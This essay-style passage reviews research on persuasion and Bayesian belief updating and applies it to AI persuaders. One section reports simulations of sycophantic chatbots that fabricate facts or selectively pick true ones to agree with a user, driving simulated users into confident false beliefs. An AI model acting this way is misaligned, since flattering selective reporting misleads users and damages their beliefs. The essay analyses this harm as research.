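Data can be more informative even when people have more reason to game it. *Stakes and Signals* examines a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same test either as a low-stakes check on schools or as a high-stakes admission exam for top universities. The score gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, as would be expected if richer students had prepared for it. Yet the high-stakes scores were more informative about how students later did at university.

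*Markets for Rhetorical Services* (Barron and Powell, 2018) explains when the same could happen with arguments. Help that improves the strongest argument a speaker can make when telling the truth makes strong arguments more informative, while help that improves the strongest argument the speaker can make when lying makes them less so. A persuader who found strong arguments 95% of the time for true claims and still only 20% of the time for false ones would be more skilled than the ordinary advocate and also more useful, since a strong argument would raise the listener's belief from 50% to 83%. The damage in the original example comes entirely from the persuader's 90% chance of finding a strong argument for a false claim.

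Help with lying also hurts people who do not use it. Suppose half of all advocates use a system that makes them highly skilled in the damaging sense, and the listener can't tell which half. A strong argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, so an honest advocate who used to raise her belief to 75% now raises it only to 58%. Barron and Powell give the historical example of pamphlets for a patent medicine called Dr. Shoop's Restorative, which were among the first mass-market advertising in the United States. The pamphlets sold the tonic well at first, but as advertising spread, customers learned that any firm could make fantastic claims about any product and grew sceptical. The American advertising market more or less collapsed until after the First World War.

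### Being certain about the wrong thing

In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018), Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack study how someone who is wrongly certain of one quantity learns about another. Their main case is a person who overestimates his own ability. If he works in a team, its results disappoint him, and he concludes that his colleagues are worse than he thought. He then takes over more of their work, the results get worse, and he blames them again.

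In a small example, a manager's output is her ability plus the state of the market, minus half the distance between her plan and the plan that suits the market. Her true ability and the true state of the market are both 0, and she starts with the right plan, also 0, but she is certain that her ability is 2.

1. She expects an output of 2 and gets 0. The only thing she is willing to blame is the market, and a market at −1.33 would explain the result.
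2. She changes her plan to −1.33. Output falls to −0.67, and she now concludes that the market is at −2.22.
3. Her estimate keeps falling until it reaches −4. She now expects 2 − 4 = −2, and she gets −2, because her plan is 4 away from the right one.

After that, nothing surprises her, and she has no reason to doubt herself. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, beliefs settle at a point like this. They also show that her beliefs then pass a statistical test comparing her forecast errors with the true noise. Her error would have stayed at 1.33 if she had been unable to change her plan, so acting on what she learned tripled it.

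A listener who is wrongly certain of the persuader's skill, or certain that she can always spot a bad argument, is in a similar position, because she can explain a surprising argument only by changing her belief about the claim. The analogy is weaker for the rest of the spiral, which requires the learner's actions to affect what she sees next. A reader can't influence what a printed article says, but someone talking to a chatbot can influence its replies, since her beliefs affect what she says to it.

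Heidhues and colleagues find that underconfidence does much less harm than overconfidence, because the person's first wrong conclusion leads to results that push her back towards the truth. But a listener who overestimates the persuader can still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose she is certain that an ordinary advocate is highly skilled, and the advocate offers three strong arguments and two weak ones for a true claim, which is a typical result. Her belief in the claim should rise from 50% to 87%, but it falls to 23% because she gives the strong arguments almost no weight and counts the weak ones heavily against the claim.

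Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested whether people hold on to a wrong belief in this way. Their subjects were 171 men, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. The men took an IQ test and estimated how they ranked. They then tried to guess hidden whole numbers between −10 and 10, with four attempts at each. After each guess they saw a score that depended on the hidden number, how close the guess was, and their true rank on the test. They also had tables of the score for every combination, so they could work out which numbers and ranks were possible.

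Among the 79 men who had overestimated themselves, by about 30 percentile points on average, guesses drifted further below the truth. Their second guess was 3.7 lower than their first, their third 4.2 lower and their fourth 4.5 lower, though the difference between the third and fourth could be due to chance. In comparison rounds, where later guesses did not affect the score, their guesses did not get worse after the second.

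The drift was about 40% smaller than the theory predicts, because some of the men revised the belief that the theory treats as fixed. Their average overestimate fell from 29 points to 17 over the session. In a separate group of 155 men, the score depended on a stranger's IQ rank instead of the guesser's own. Men who overestimated the stranger made smaller errors than men who overestimated themselves, and more of them had the correct rank by the end (27% compared with 18%).

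This gives some reason to hope that listeners would revise their beliefs about a persuader's skill more readily than their beliefs about their own judgement. But these men knew that rank affected the score, and the tables showed them what each rank would imply. A listener who has never considered that the persuader might be unusually skilled has no similar prompt to do so.

### Sources that more evidence cannot tell apart

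Even a listener who has considered every possibility may be unable to learn which is true. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) studies a source that receives a long series of clues about a claim, each 75% accurate, and sends a message after each one. The listener can see any number of messages but never the clues. The table shows how often each of four kinds of source would send a message that supports the claim.

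| Source | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: passes on every clue | 75% | 25% |
| Slanting: passes on favourable clues, tosses a coin over the rest | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Mimicking: ignores the clues and supports the claim 75% of the time | 75% | 75% |
| Mirroring: reverses every clue | 25% | 75% |

If the listener knows that the source is either honest or slanting, she can eventually work out both which it is and what is true, because the four possible frequencies are all different. Cheng and Hsiaw's 2022 version of the paper uses the slanting source to make the point that a rational listener can see through a good deal of bias if she has enough messages and knows what form the bias could take.

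She can't do this if the source could be either honest or mimicking. A frequency of 75% could come from an honest source and a true claim, or from a mimicking source whether the claim is true or false. If she began 50% sure of the claim and 90% sure that the source was honest, her confidence in the claim settles at 91%, however many messages follow. If she began only 50% sure that the source was honest, it settles at 67%.

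With a mirroring source, different listeners can move in opposite directions after seeing the same messages. Suppose two listeners each start 50% sure of a claim, and 75% of the messages support it. The listener who starts 90% sure that the source is honest becomes 90% sure of the claim, while the one who gives honesty only a 30% chance becomes 30% sure of it.

Cheng and Hsiaw call misleading messages doublespeak when their long-run pattern matches what another kind of source would send if the truth were the opposite. They prove that listeners always learn the truth only if no source uses doublespeak or sends pure noise. Letting listeners pay for a fact-check does not remove doublespeak, because not everyone will pay. A source that cares enough about its reputation may stop using doublespeak, though in some cases it then says nothing informative.

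The correction in the advocate example has the same weakness. The listener became suspicious because the persuader offered strong arguments too often. If a highly skilled persuader offered them only 60% of the time, the listener could not tell it from an ordinary advocate with a true claim.

*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) shows how far this kind of restraint can go when the persuader cannot lie. In the model, an expert knows every argument for and against an option, such as an investment, and can reveal any of them but cannot invent or alter one. The expert is either honest and reveals everything, or is a persuader who wants the option chosen regardless of its merits. The listener does not know which type the expert is or how many arguments exist.

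An honest expert would hardly ever have arguments on only one side, so the listener would recognise a persuader who revealed none against the option. The persuader therefore reveals every argument in favour and some of those against. The listener ignores the arguments against the option, unless the report is so balanced that only an honest expert would give it. Those arguments are true, but she can't tell from them how many others the expert has hidden. She relies instead on the number of arguments in favour, which honest experts and persuaders both reveal in full.

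Dziuda also finds that a better-informed expert can be less useful to the listener. If the expert has seen most of the arguments, the listener learns more from an honest report, but she is less sure how many arguments the expert could be hiding. When she thinks the expert is probably a persuader, she may prefer a less-informed one. She also does better when she knows the subject well enough to estimate how many arguments there should be.

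### What carries over to AI

Whether the persuader is a person or an AI, a listener who hears a surprisingly persuasive message must judge how much of its force comes from the truth and how much from the persuader's skill. She also can't tell two kinds of source apart by their messages if both send the same ones. Other parts of this theory fit AI less well. The listeners in Frankel and Kartik's and Dziuda's models know how skill or honesty varies among the people they might face. But experience with one AI system may be a poor guide to its successor, so even a listener who allows for some variation may not allow for enough to include the system she is talking to.

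In Frankel and Kartik's models, gaming is costly, which limits how much of it people do, but a language model can draft many arguments and keep the best with very little effort, which corresponds to a higher m. Reputation can deter doublespeak only if the source has something to lose. A developer has a reputation to protect, but it may never hear about a misleading argument made in a private conversation.

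The same AI system talks to a great many people, so testers can measure both of the probabilities the listener needs by having it argue for claims they already know to be true or false. Jones and colleagues' first experiment made this kind of measurement. Few human advocates argue enough comparable cases to be measured this way. However, the results for an AI system hold only for the version, kind of question and audience tested.

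In all these models, the source also has a stable aim. A chatbot may have no conclusion of its own to argue for, and may instead support whatever the user seems to believe.

### A chatbot that agrees with its user

This tendency to support the user's stated opinion is called sycophancy. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wanted to know whether it could explain reported cases of people who became sure of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. They simulated a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

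1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in line with her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it gives whichever report best supports the opinion she has just stated.
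4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot is sycophantic in a fixed proportion of rounds. Chandra and colleagues varied this proportion from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and they cite an estimate of 50–70% for leading models of the time. The user starts with 50% confidence in the falsehood, and each conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each setting and counted the users who ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

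They compared two kinds of user. The naive user takes the chatbot to be impartial. The informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and exactly how it chooses what to report when it is, but not how often it is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate of sycophancy as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about the rate and the question together. They tested each kind of user with a chatbot that could fabricate facts and with one that could only select among true ones.

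| User and chatbot | Rates of sycophancy at which spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, fabricating | 10% and above | Rises to half of all conversations at 100% |
| Naive, factual | 10% and above | Rises, but less than with fabrication |
| Informed, fabricating | 10% to 50% | Much lower than for the naive user, and declines from 60% |
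| Informed, factual | 20% and above | Lower than for the naive user, but rises with sycophancy |

After each report, the naive user multiplies her odds on the answer it supports by 1.5, so to become 99% sure of the falsehood she needs twelve more reports for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. A chatbot that always fabricates support gives her no information about the truth, and she becomes sure of whichever answer she happened to lean towards early on.

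True facts can also mislead her. A fully sycophantic but factual chatbot needs only one of its two facts to support what she says, so it can find a true supporting fact 64% of the time when she states the falsehood and 84% of the time when she states the truth. At the start, the facts she sees favour the truth overall. But once she is more than 71% sure of the falsehood, she states it so often that most of the facts she sees support it, which tends to strengthen her belief further. With these settings, about 15% of naive users would eventually reach 99% confidence in the falsehood without hearing anything untrue.

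Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that fabricates at random, without regard to what the user says. It caused fewer spirals in naive users than the sycophantic chatbot did at every rate above zero. This supports their claim that agreement does harm beyond that caused by false information.

On average, the informed user learns roughly how sycophantic the chatbot is. If it is highly sycophantic, she generally stops relying on it and her belief stays near 50%. If it is only slightly sycophantic, she generally discounts its reports somewhat and still learns the truth. A very sycophantic chatbot that fabricates is less successful at misleading her than a moderately sycophantic one because it is easy to detect.

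The user has more trouble with the factual chatbot. Chandra and colleagues suggest that its selection of facts is harder to detect, and their model's settings support this. An impartial chatbot supports the user's stated opinion 40% of the time when that opinion is false and 60% when it is true. A sycophantic chatbot that fabricates supports it every time. A factual sycophantic chatbot supports it 64% of the time when it is false and 84% when it is true, which is much closer to the impartial chatbot.

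The title's phrase "ideal Bayesians" covers both a naive and an informed user. The naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly but is certain that the chatbot is impartial when it isn't, so her failures show how a false assumption can mislead someone who reasons well. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal users as an upper limit on how robust people could be, but this doesn't hold for the naive user, because a person who underinfers or ignores the chatbot would spiral less often than she does. The result for the informed user is more surprising because her assumptions are right.

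### How often can an informed listener be badly wrong?

The informed user's risk has an upper limit that does not depend on the details of the simulation. This holds if her model of the chatbot is correct and her prior matches the actual distribution of sycophancy rates. Consider a large number of conversations, half about true claims and half about false ones, each of which stops if she reaches 99% confidence in the claim. Because her probabilities are correct, at least 99% of the claims in the stopped conversations must be true.

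Let *a* be the share of conversations about true claims that stop in this way, and *b* the share of conversations about false ones. Then:

a ÷ (a + b) ≥ 0.99, so b ≤ a ÷ 99

Since *a* cannot exceed 1, *b* cannot exceed 1/99. Averaged over her prior, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most about 1%. This limit holds however long the conversation lasts, and whether the chatbot fabricates or sticks to facts.

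That is compatible with what Chandra and colleagues found, because they compared the informed user's rate with her rate when the chatbot was impartial. With 10,000 conversations per setting, they could reliably detect a rise of about 0.2 percentage points from a rate near 0.5%, so a difference can be statistically clear and still affect very few users. They acknowledge that some increases are small but argue that small rates matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". The informed user is still vulnerable, but on average at least 98% of such users never reach the threshold.

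The ceiling is much higher for weaker beliefs. For a confidence threshold *q* and a prior *p* that the false claim is true, the general formula is:

chance of ever reaching q ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

With a prior of 50%, the ceiling is 1 in 9 for reaching 90% confidence and 1 in 3 for reaching 75%. For the judge, who started at 30% and convicted at 50%, it is 3/7, exactly the share of innocent defendants that the prosecutor got convicted. Knowing the persuader's methods protects a listener well against becoming nearly certain of something false. It protects her much less if she acts when she is only fairly confident, such as when she cancels a vaccination because she thinks the vaccine is probably unsafe.

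The 1% is also an average over all the chatbots her prior allows for, and she may be talking to one of the more dangerous ones. If real chatbots all had sycophancy rates between 50% and 70%, her prior, which is uniform over all rates, would give that range only a fifth of its weight. The ceiling for the chatbots she actually meets would then be five times as high, at 5%.

The same reasoning applies to persuasive skill. If a listener starts at 50% and assigns prior probability *w* to the persuader's true skill, the chance that this persuader ever makes her 99% sure of a false claim is at most 1/(99*w*). If the persuader is in fact highly skilled, this limit is about 10% for the listener who gave high skill a 10% chance, and about 50% for one who gave it a 2% chance. If she gave it less than 1%, the limit exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out.

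## Laboratory tasks with a calculable right answer

Theorists choose which errors the listeners in these models make. To find out which errors real people make, psychologists in the 1960s began to set problems in which the experimenter fixes the prior and the likelihood ratio, so that anyone can calculate the correct answer with Bayes' rule. Economists still use this design.

### Chips from a hidden bag

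Suppose one bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How probable is it that they came from the mostly red bag?

The correct answer is 97%, but most people say 70% or 80%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four extra red chips raise the odds from even to about 30 to 1.

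Grether's formula, which described the errors of the judge in the prosecutor example, turns into a straight line when both sides are written as logarithms:

log posterior odds = α × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio

Researchers give participants many problems with different priors and evidence, then estimate α and β by regression. When the two bags start out equally likely, the log prior odds are zero and α drops out, so any error must come from β. Someone who answers 75% to the problem above has a β of about 0.32.

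*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) pooled the results of 16 papers that used this kind of task. The average β was 0.20 overall and 0.38 in the experiments that paid people for accuracy. At 0.38, people treat evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 as if the ratio were 2.4. Underinference was "by far the dominant direction of bias".

These averages are so low partly because many of the problems used large samples, which people handle worst. After a single chip, the average β was 0.70. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used two decks of cards, one with two-thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one-third. They showed different groups samples of 6, 12 or 60 cards, always with twice as many *a* cards as *b* cards. The correct probabilities that the sample came from the first deck are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%, but the median answers were 68%, 70% and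 70%. People seem to look mainly at the proportion of *a* cards, but the correct answer depends on how many more *a* cards than *b* cards there are.

People also neglect base rates. Benjamin's pooled estimate of α is 0.60, so someone given a prior of 10% reasons as if it were about 21%. Underinference and base-rate neglect can occur together, and which one has the larger effect on the final answer depends on the problem. If the prior and the evidence point in opposite directions, a person who underweights both may seem to overreact to the evidence.

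An argument usually unfolds over time, so experiments that ask for a new answer after each piece of evidence are closer to persuasion. In eight papers reporting such experiments, the average β was 0.53 and the average α was 0.88. Suppose a listener with these values hears the ordinary advocate from the earlier example, whose strong arguments each have a likelihood ratio of 3. After one strong argument, she should be 75% sure but is only 64% sure. After five, she should be 99.6% sure but is only 91% sure. She never gets past about 99.2%, however many she hears, because each new argument makes her give less weight to all the earlier ones.

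Participants differed a good deal in how much they updated, which the averages don't show. In several of the experiments, between a third and a half did not change their answer when they received a new piece of evidence.

In one experiment that Benjamin describes, participants saw the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and their underinference disappeared, with most of the change coming in the first ten problems. When the experimenters then gave them a new kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right, the participants overinferred. They had learned to give more extreme answers without getting better at judging evidence. In another experiment, undergraduates who had spent 114 hours in lectures, demonstrations and problem-solving sessions on probability gave answers much closer to Bayes' rule than beginners did.

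### Overreacting to weak evidence

Almost all of this work used fairly strong evidence. In every paper Benjamin surveyed that showed people one signal of this symmetric kind, the signal pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested weaker signals in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*.

In one experiment, 500 people recruited online were told about two decks of cards, one green and one purple. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades. A computer picked a deck at random and drew one card. Participants saw its suit and gave the probability that it came from each deck. The imbalance varied, so the suit pointed to the right deck between about 50.5% and 95% of the time. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards so that people could not read off a round number. Each person played twelve rounds, and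 better answers raised their chance of a $100 bonus.

Participants treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two-thirds as strong. If strength is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the curve that best fits their answers is:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The table shows what this curve implies for a person who starts at 50%.

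| Correct belief after one card | Belief on the fitted curve | Weight given to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 60% | 61% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.86 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.68 |

The changeover comes at about 64%. When both decks had the same composition, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, so people were not simply reluctant to leave their answer at 50%.

A second experiment, with 500 people, also varied the prior and produced the same pattern. Participants showed slight base-rate neglect when signals were strong but gave the prior its proper weight when signals were weak.

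People rarely know the exact probabilities in real decisions, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game went on. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, but one in the last two minutes can be strong evidence. They compared the fans' estimates with those of a calculator built from the records of past professional games. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of the correct weight.

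They then looked for the same pattern in market prices, which can be read as probabilities. Nobody knows the correct probability in a real market, so they relied on Augenblick and Rabin's result that a correct reasoner's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In prices from about 260,000 sporting events on the Betfair exchange, beliefs moved too much early in games and too little near the end. Beliefs implied by the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much until roughly two weeks before the options expired, after which the excess disappeared or reversed.

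The market evidence is weaker than the experiments. A price reflects which traders are active and their attitude to risk, as well as what people believe, and base-rate neglect can also produce too much movement. But neither problem affects the card tasks with an even prior, and different causes are unlikely to have produced the same reversal in all these settings.

### Knowing the direction but not the strength

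Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that people can usually tell which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Because people know their estimate is rough, they adjust it towards a moderate strength, which raises their estimate for weak evidence and lowers it for strong evidence.

If the explanation is right, people with more precise estimates should err less, and several measures support this. The pattern was weaker in people whose answers were more consistent, in people who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, and in later rounds, when participants had had more practice. It also seemed weaker in people who were more certain of their answers, though that result was less clear.

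Arguments appear to fit this account well, since a listener nearly always knows which side an argument favours but seldom knows how much it should change her belief. But the account also assumes that her rough estimate of an argument's strength is right on average, and a persuader tries to undermine that assumption by making weak evidence look strong. Her habit of pulling estimates towards the middle would then protect her a little when an argument seems overwhelming, but harm her when it seems slight.

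*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) extends the explanation to evidence whose strength depends on several features, such as how reliable a source is and how much of its evidence one has seen. In the paper's model, people begin with an estimate based on past experience and adjust it only for the features they notice. People who neglect one feature overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as in the card task, but those who neglect several may overreact to both, because missing one feature can make them too sensitive to another. The strength of an argument depends on many features, so we may not be able to infer from the card results whether people overreact or underreact to a strong argument.

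### Twenty weak points

The extra weight people give to a single weak signal hardly matters, since it moves them to 52% instead of 51%. It could matter a great deal if a persuader supplied many such signals, as AI systems do when they fill a conversation with facts.

Suppose a listener is 50% sure of a claim and hears twenty independent arguments for it, each of a kind that points to the truth 51% of the time. Each argument has a likelihood ratio of 51/49, or about 1.04. Together they multiply her odds by (51/49)²⁰, which is 2.2, so she should end up 69% sure. If she gives each argument double weight, her odds rise to 5 to 1 and she ends up 83% sure. Her confidence rises by 33 percentage points instead of 19, although none of her individual errors is larger than about one percentage point.

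This is an inference from how people treated single cards. It assumes that she keeps a running total and adds each point at double weight, and there are good reasons to doubt that people do this.

One reason is that people react less to several signals than to a single signal of the same total strength, which Augenblick and colleagues found in the same experiment by showing people several cards at once. The difference was about the same at all strengths. In Benjamin's pooled data, the weight people give a sample grows roughly with the 0.41 power of its size, when it should grow in direct proportion. If that held here, twenty points would count for only 3.4 times as much as one.

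*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models a person who underweights her prior every time she receives a new signal. Because her prior contains everything she has heard so far, each signal loses influence as later ones arrive, as if she were forgetting it. Her beliefs keep swinging with the latest signals and never settle, even with unlimited evidence.

In this model, a weak point in favour of a claim can lower her belief in it. If she is 90% sure and has an α of 0.88, hearing one of the twenty points lowers her belief to about 88%, even if she gives the point double weight. The new evidence raises her belief by less than underweighting her prior lowers it. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that a persuader who is happy with what such a listener already believes may do better to say nothing, even with favourable evidence to offer.

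People may also combine evidence by a rule that doesn't involve adding. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, posed a question about a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests are independent for babies with the trait and for babies without it. If a baby tests positive on both, how likely is it to have the trait?

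The correct probability after positive results on both tests is 98.3%. A positive result on test A alone raises the probability from 1% to 70%, which moves the odds from 1:99 to 7:3, a likelihood ratio of 231. A positive result on test B alone raises it from 1% to 20%, which moves the odds from 1:99 to 1:4, a ratio of about 25. Applying both ratios to the prior odds gives nearly 58:1. In surveys of students in New York and East Anglia, only a small minority reached the correct conclusion. Common answers were 14%, from multiplying 70% and 20%; 20%, from taking the lower figure; 45%, from averaging them; 70%, from taking the higher; and 76%, from calculating the chance that at least one of two independent events would happen.

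Under most of these rules, a second positive test absurdly fails to raise the probability above what the better test gave by itself. Piccione and Rubinstein did not pay for correct answers or try to estimate how common each rule is. Their tests, with a likelihood ratio of 231, are far stronger evidence than anything in the card experiments. They seem weak because they leave a rare trait uncertain. So the result shows that people combine evidence badly, and does not contradict the finding that people overweight a single weak signal.

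The table applies these possibilities to the twenty points. In every row except the first, the listener gives a point double weight when she hears it by itself.

| How she combines twenty points | Belief at the end |
|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 69% |
| Adds each one to a running total | 83% |
| Adds each one, but underweights her prior each time (α = 0.88) | 65% |
| Treats them as one sample and discounts its size | 57% |
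| Averages the probabilities they suggest | 52% |

An α of about 0.92 would exactly cancel the doubling. Benjamin's figure of 0.88 comes from experiments with stronger evidence, and Augenblick and colleagues found no base-rate neglect with weak cards or with early baskets. That is some reason to prefer the 83%, but the discount for sample size is a reason against it. It is therefore unclear whether many weak points persuade people too much or too little, and the answer may depend on how the points arrive. People seem to update separately on each batch of evidence they receive. If so, a persuader who raises one point at a time and gets a reaction to each would come closer to the running total than one who lists the same points together.

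Listeners may also seek out the kind of evidence they misjudge. In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants who could pay to see cards bought too many that gave weak evidence and too few that gave strong evidence.

### Claims people already have opinions about

*How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025) kept the calculable benchmark but replaced the green and purple decks, in which nobody has a stake, with factual statements, some of them politically charged. Participants gave their own probability that a statement was true, then received a signal whose accuracy they knew.

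Participants gave too little weight to both their priors and the signals, as in the tasks with chips, and the underweighting of both was greater when the statement was political. Some had said they were 0% or 100% sure, which under Bayes' rule no evidence can change, but they still changed their estimates when the evidence contradicted them. People who say "zero" therefore do not seem to mean it literally, which is mildly encouraging for a listener who sees no chance that a persuader is highly skilled. It is less clear that this would help someone who has never thought of the possibility.

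Agranov and Detkova mainly studied whether people can predict how evidence will change someone else's mind, as every persuader must. They told each participant another person's prior and how accurate that person's source was. When the two people had the same prior, participants expected the other's belief to stay the same on average, as the martingale property requires. When the priors differed, participants expected evidence to move the other person's belief toward their own, as Kartik, Lee and Suen's theorem implies they should. But they expected an accurate source to move it only slightly further than a poor one.

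Agranov and Detkova also compared these predictions with what the other people did, and found them remarkably accurate. The largest errors came when both people held extreme views on opposite sides. Participants then overestimated how far the evidence would move the other person, because they underestimated how much that person's prior would count. If that carries over to arguments, human persuaders will tend to be overconfident with the audiences that disagree with them most. A system with data on how thousands of people responded could avoid this mistake.

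### Advice from an AI system

Some recent experiments use an AI system as the source of evidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on grammar correction, travel planning and questions about images. The assistant's answers followed a script, so its accuracy on each task was fixed. Across 7,200 trials, participants chose whether to accept its output and reported how accurate they thought it was.

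Participants updated in the right direction but at roughly half the Bayesian rate. Suppose someone thinks an assistant is 70% accurate, and holds that view as firmly as if she had already seen ten of its answers. After seeing one mistake, she should lower her estimate to about 64%, but at half the Bayesian rate she would lower it only to about 67%. Expectations also carried over between tasks. When a participant's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was three to four points higher at the start of the next.

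Biswas and colleagues regard this carry-over as irrational, but that seems too strict. A system that makes grammar mistakes may well be worse at planning too, and a Bayesian who thought so would also carry over some of her estimate. The slow updating within a task is a clearer error. It also bears directly on persuasion, because people were updating their beliefs about the system's reliability, not about any claim it argued for. A listener who has misjudged an AI persuader has to correct the same kind of belief, and people in these tasks were slow to do so even though the evidence was plain and nobody was trying to hide it.

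A different pattern appeared when the AI gave a verdict. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, meaning whatever produces the message), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An on-screen AI assistant then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. Each participant saw 160 faces, which gave 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

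Participants who already held a firm view hardly changed it when the AI agreed, but changed it a lot when the AI contradicted them. Those who were unsure to begin with changed their view by an amount in between. On average, the AI's advice that a person was over 21 had no effect once the participant was already about 62% sure of it.

Bayes' rule with a fixed likelihood ratio gives almost the opposite pattern. If the AI's answer of "over 21" has a likelihood ratio of 4, it should raise the probability someone assigns to that answer from 2% to 8%, from 33% to 67%, or from 90% to 97%. Beliefs near the middle should move most, and someone who is nearly certain should barely respond to being contradicted.

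This does not prove that the participants were irrational. Half of them knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, and Kovach and colleagues point out that without likelihoods there is no single Bayesian answer to compare them with. The other half learned how often the AI gave each verdict for people over and under 21, and they behaved in much the same way. But even for them the correct Bayesian answer is uncertain, because the AI and the participant were looking at the same photograph. A face that looks old for its age may fool both, in which case the AI's agreement adds little. A Bayesian model that allows for this dependence can fit almost any pattern of updating, except changes by people who had first answered 0% or 100%, and some of those people did change their answers.

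In the simulations of sycophantic chatbots by Chandra and colleagues, the naive user gives every supporting report the same weight, no matter how sure she already is. People in the photograph experiment hardly responded when an AI confirmed a belief they already held firmly, which suggests that bare agreement would cause fewer spirals than it does in the simulations. However, a chatbot also gives reasons when it agrees, and a new reason may move someone whom repeated agreement would not.

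Professionals also make errors when they use AI advice. Kovach and colleagues describe work by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz on radiologists who estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays with the help of an AI prediction. In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect, and they treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

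These errors partly offset each other, because treating dependent evidence as independent makes a radiologist count the shared information twice, while underweighting the AI makes her count its prediction less. Correcting only one error could therefore make her estimates worse. Overall, AI help did not make the radiologists more accurate, according to *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites this finding alongside a clinical trial in which a chatbot diagnosed difficult cases better than physicians did, but giving physicians access to the chatbot did not improve their diagnoses.

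In all three of these studies, people seem to have discounted what the machine told them or what they learned about it. In Jones and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants often adopted an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. That AI argued for its answer in conversation, while the machines in the other three studies supplied outputs, one-line verdicts or percentages. The tasks and participants also differed, so the contrast does not show that arguing explains the different results. But it does make underreaction to an AI's verdict poor evidence that people will resist its arguments.

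### Wrong beliefs and good decisions

Errors in belief need not lead to bad decisions. Mu and colleagues reanalysed four experiments in which 382 participants saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages. Most participants only had to say which cage the balls had come from. Only about half followed Bayes' rule even approximately, and many of those applied it erratically. Yet on average, a participant's chance of picking the right cage was 96% of the chance a perfect Bayesian would have had.

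People lose nothing by underinferring when they choose between the bags, because the choice depends only on which side of 50% their belief falls. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that the chips came from the mostly red bag picks the same bag as someone who correctly says 97%.

This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from laboratory studies that people are hopeless at using evidence, but it has limits. The measure is lenient in close cases. If the correct probability is 55%, a person who picks the wrong cage every time still scores 82%. The result also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A doctor who should operate only when she is 90% sure of a diagnosis would wrongly decide not to operate if she were 75% sure when the evidence supported 97%. Mu and colleagues show that only someone with correct beliefs can make the best choice for every set of payoffs.

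The evidence in these experiments was random, and most samples were far enough from the borderline for a moderate error to be harmless. A persuader who knows the listener's errors, however, will choose evidence that exploits them. By the same measure, the judge with base-rate neglect in the prosecutor example had an efficiency of only 77%. Her errors would have done much less harm if the prosecutor had not designed the investigation around them.

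Mu and colleagues gave the same problems to several versions of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, released in 2022, ignored the prior and scored 75%. GPT-4 scored 93%, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 99%. By then, an AI adviser would have applied Bayes' rule more accurately than the listener on this narrow kind of problem, and so would an AI persuader working out how strong its own evidence was.

### The likelihood ratio of an essay

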